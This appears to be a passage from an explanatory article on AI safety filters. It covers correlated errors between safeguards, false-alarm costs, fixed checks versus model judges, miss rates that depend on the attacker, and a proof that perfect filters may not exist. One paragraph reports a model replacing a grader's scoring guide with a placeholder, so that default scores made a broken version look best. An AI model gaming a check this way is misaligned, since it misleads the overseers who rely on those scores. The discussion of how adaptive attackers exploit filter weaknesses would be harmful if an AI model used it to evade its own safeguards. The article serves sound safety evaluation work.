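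The same thing happened with harmless requests. For 60 of 100 harmless lookalikes, at least one of the seven safeguards led the model to refuse when tested separately. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had led the model to refuse. The experiment used a weakly protected model and deliberately simple safeguards, so these figures don't describe current products. But they are a good reason to test the complete system and not just its parts.

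Much of the correlation seems to come from the requests. Among the six weaker safeguards, 71% of the correlation disappeared after Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each request got a harmful reply from the unprotected model. If some requests are harder to handle, two filters with different designs won't make independent errors.

A second filter also adds false alarms. Two filters with independent false-alarm rates of 0.5% would together block almost 100,000 harmless requests a day. Each extra filter can also add delay, which Kumar and colleagues count as another drawback for users.

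A developer can instead use the second filter to check the first one's blocks and overturn those it disagrees with. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from about 50,000 a day to 250, but the miss rate would rise from 2% to about 4%. Four in five blocks would then be correct. If the errors were correlated, false alarms would fall much less, because the second filter would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

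### Fixed checks and model verdicts

A fixed check applies an exact rule, such as a list of forbidden texts or a limit on what an AI agent may do, so it gives the same verdict every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a fixed check's rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. The argument is about systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a third approves the changes, so it applies to safety filters only by analogy.

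In about 50 rounds of such changes, Wahi's system rejected or reversed 13. The model had approved six of these, but they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rewording a grader's instructions didn't make it more reliable either. Over four attempts, its exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46% to 43%. Making it write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 52%, a gain of only five of the 54 cases.

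A fixed check that can only add blocks can't increase a safety filter's miss rate, and it is well suited to critical inputs. If the product compares each request with a stored list, it will block those exact texts on every run, even if the filter's verdict varies. But the list won't catch paraphrases, and a broad list of suspicious words would cause many false alarms.

The argument for relying on a model's verdict is that harm usually depends on meaning. Wahi keeps a model in the system for this reason, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support the argument. One of their safeguards was a simple text statistic that used no model, set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. It blocked no harmful prompts in any of three classes of attack, while the guard model blocked 96% to 98% in each.

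Fixed rules can also go wrong by accident. In an early version of Wahi's system, the model replaced a grader's scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's answers became unreadable, so the test program recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for each one. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken version as the best.

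Fixed checks work best when the harm is an action rather than text. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a named list of actions if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one. For example, an AI agent without permission to transfer money can't transfer it, whatever the filter decides about the request. It therefore seems best to let fixed checks override a model's approval wherever the developer can define exactly what is forbidden, and to rely on the model for everything else.

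### What no pass rate covers

A pass rate describes only inputs like those in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of attempts by one kind of automated attacker but 19% by another, which made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. The miss rate depends on the attacker, so the filter has no single true rate.

Attackers who adapt to the filter are a particular problem because they look for the inputs on which it is weakest. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from one use of the product. If an attacker makes the request with probability α, succeeds with probability σ, and then causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss is at least ασλ, whatever the filter's average error. If one request in a million comes from a skilled attacker who succeeds half the time, a product with 10 million requests a day will have an average of five successful attacks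 a day. Lowering the miss rate on ordinary harmful requests won't reduce that number.

Some harms are too rare or too severe for testing to rule out, as Kaur's calculations for tests with no failures show. In those cases, the developer has to rely on other measures, such as limiting who can use the product or removing the dangerous ability from the main model. If nobody can measure the miss rate precisely, the developer can also block a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology, which leaves the filter fewer difficult distinctions to make.

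### Why a perfect filter may not exist

Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, no filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything else. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and assume the main model could produce any finite text. A perfect filter then exists only if the policy is decidable, which means some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a text is forbidden.

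An algorithm that decides the policy would itself be a perfect filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could use it to build such an algorithm. To check whether a text is forbidden, they could try every prompt and random seed until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually, and then run the filter on the result. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, there can't be a perfect filter.

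One undecidable policy forbids every program that would ever perform a harmful action. Someone could write a program that runs another program and performs the harmful action only if the other program finishes. A perfect filter would therefore have to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

For an undecidable policy, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. Making the verdicts random doesn't help, because any random filter is wrong at least half the time on at least one text.

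The result matters less in practice than it may seem to. Real products limit the length of a reply, so the number of possible replies is finite, and a table of correct verdicts for all of them would be a perfect filter. Such a table may be impossible to build, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof also sets no minimum for the average error, since the infinitely many mistakes it implies could all be on texts that nobody will ever write. Many policies, such as a ban on a list of phrases, are also decidable. Amer and colleagues recommend that requirements based on meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of attacker it applies to.
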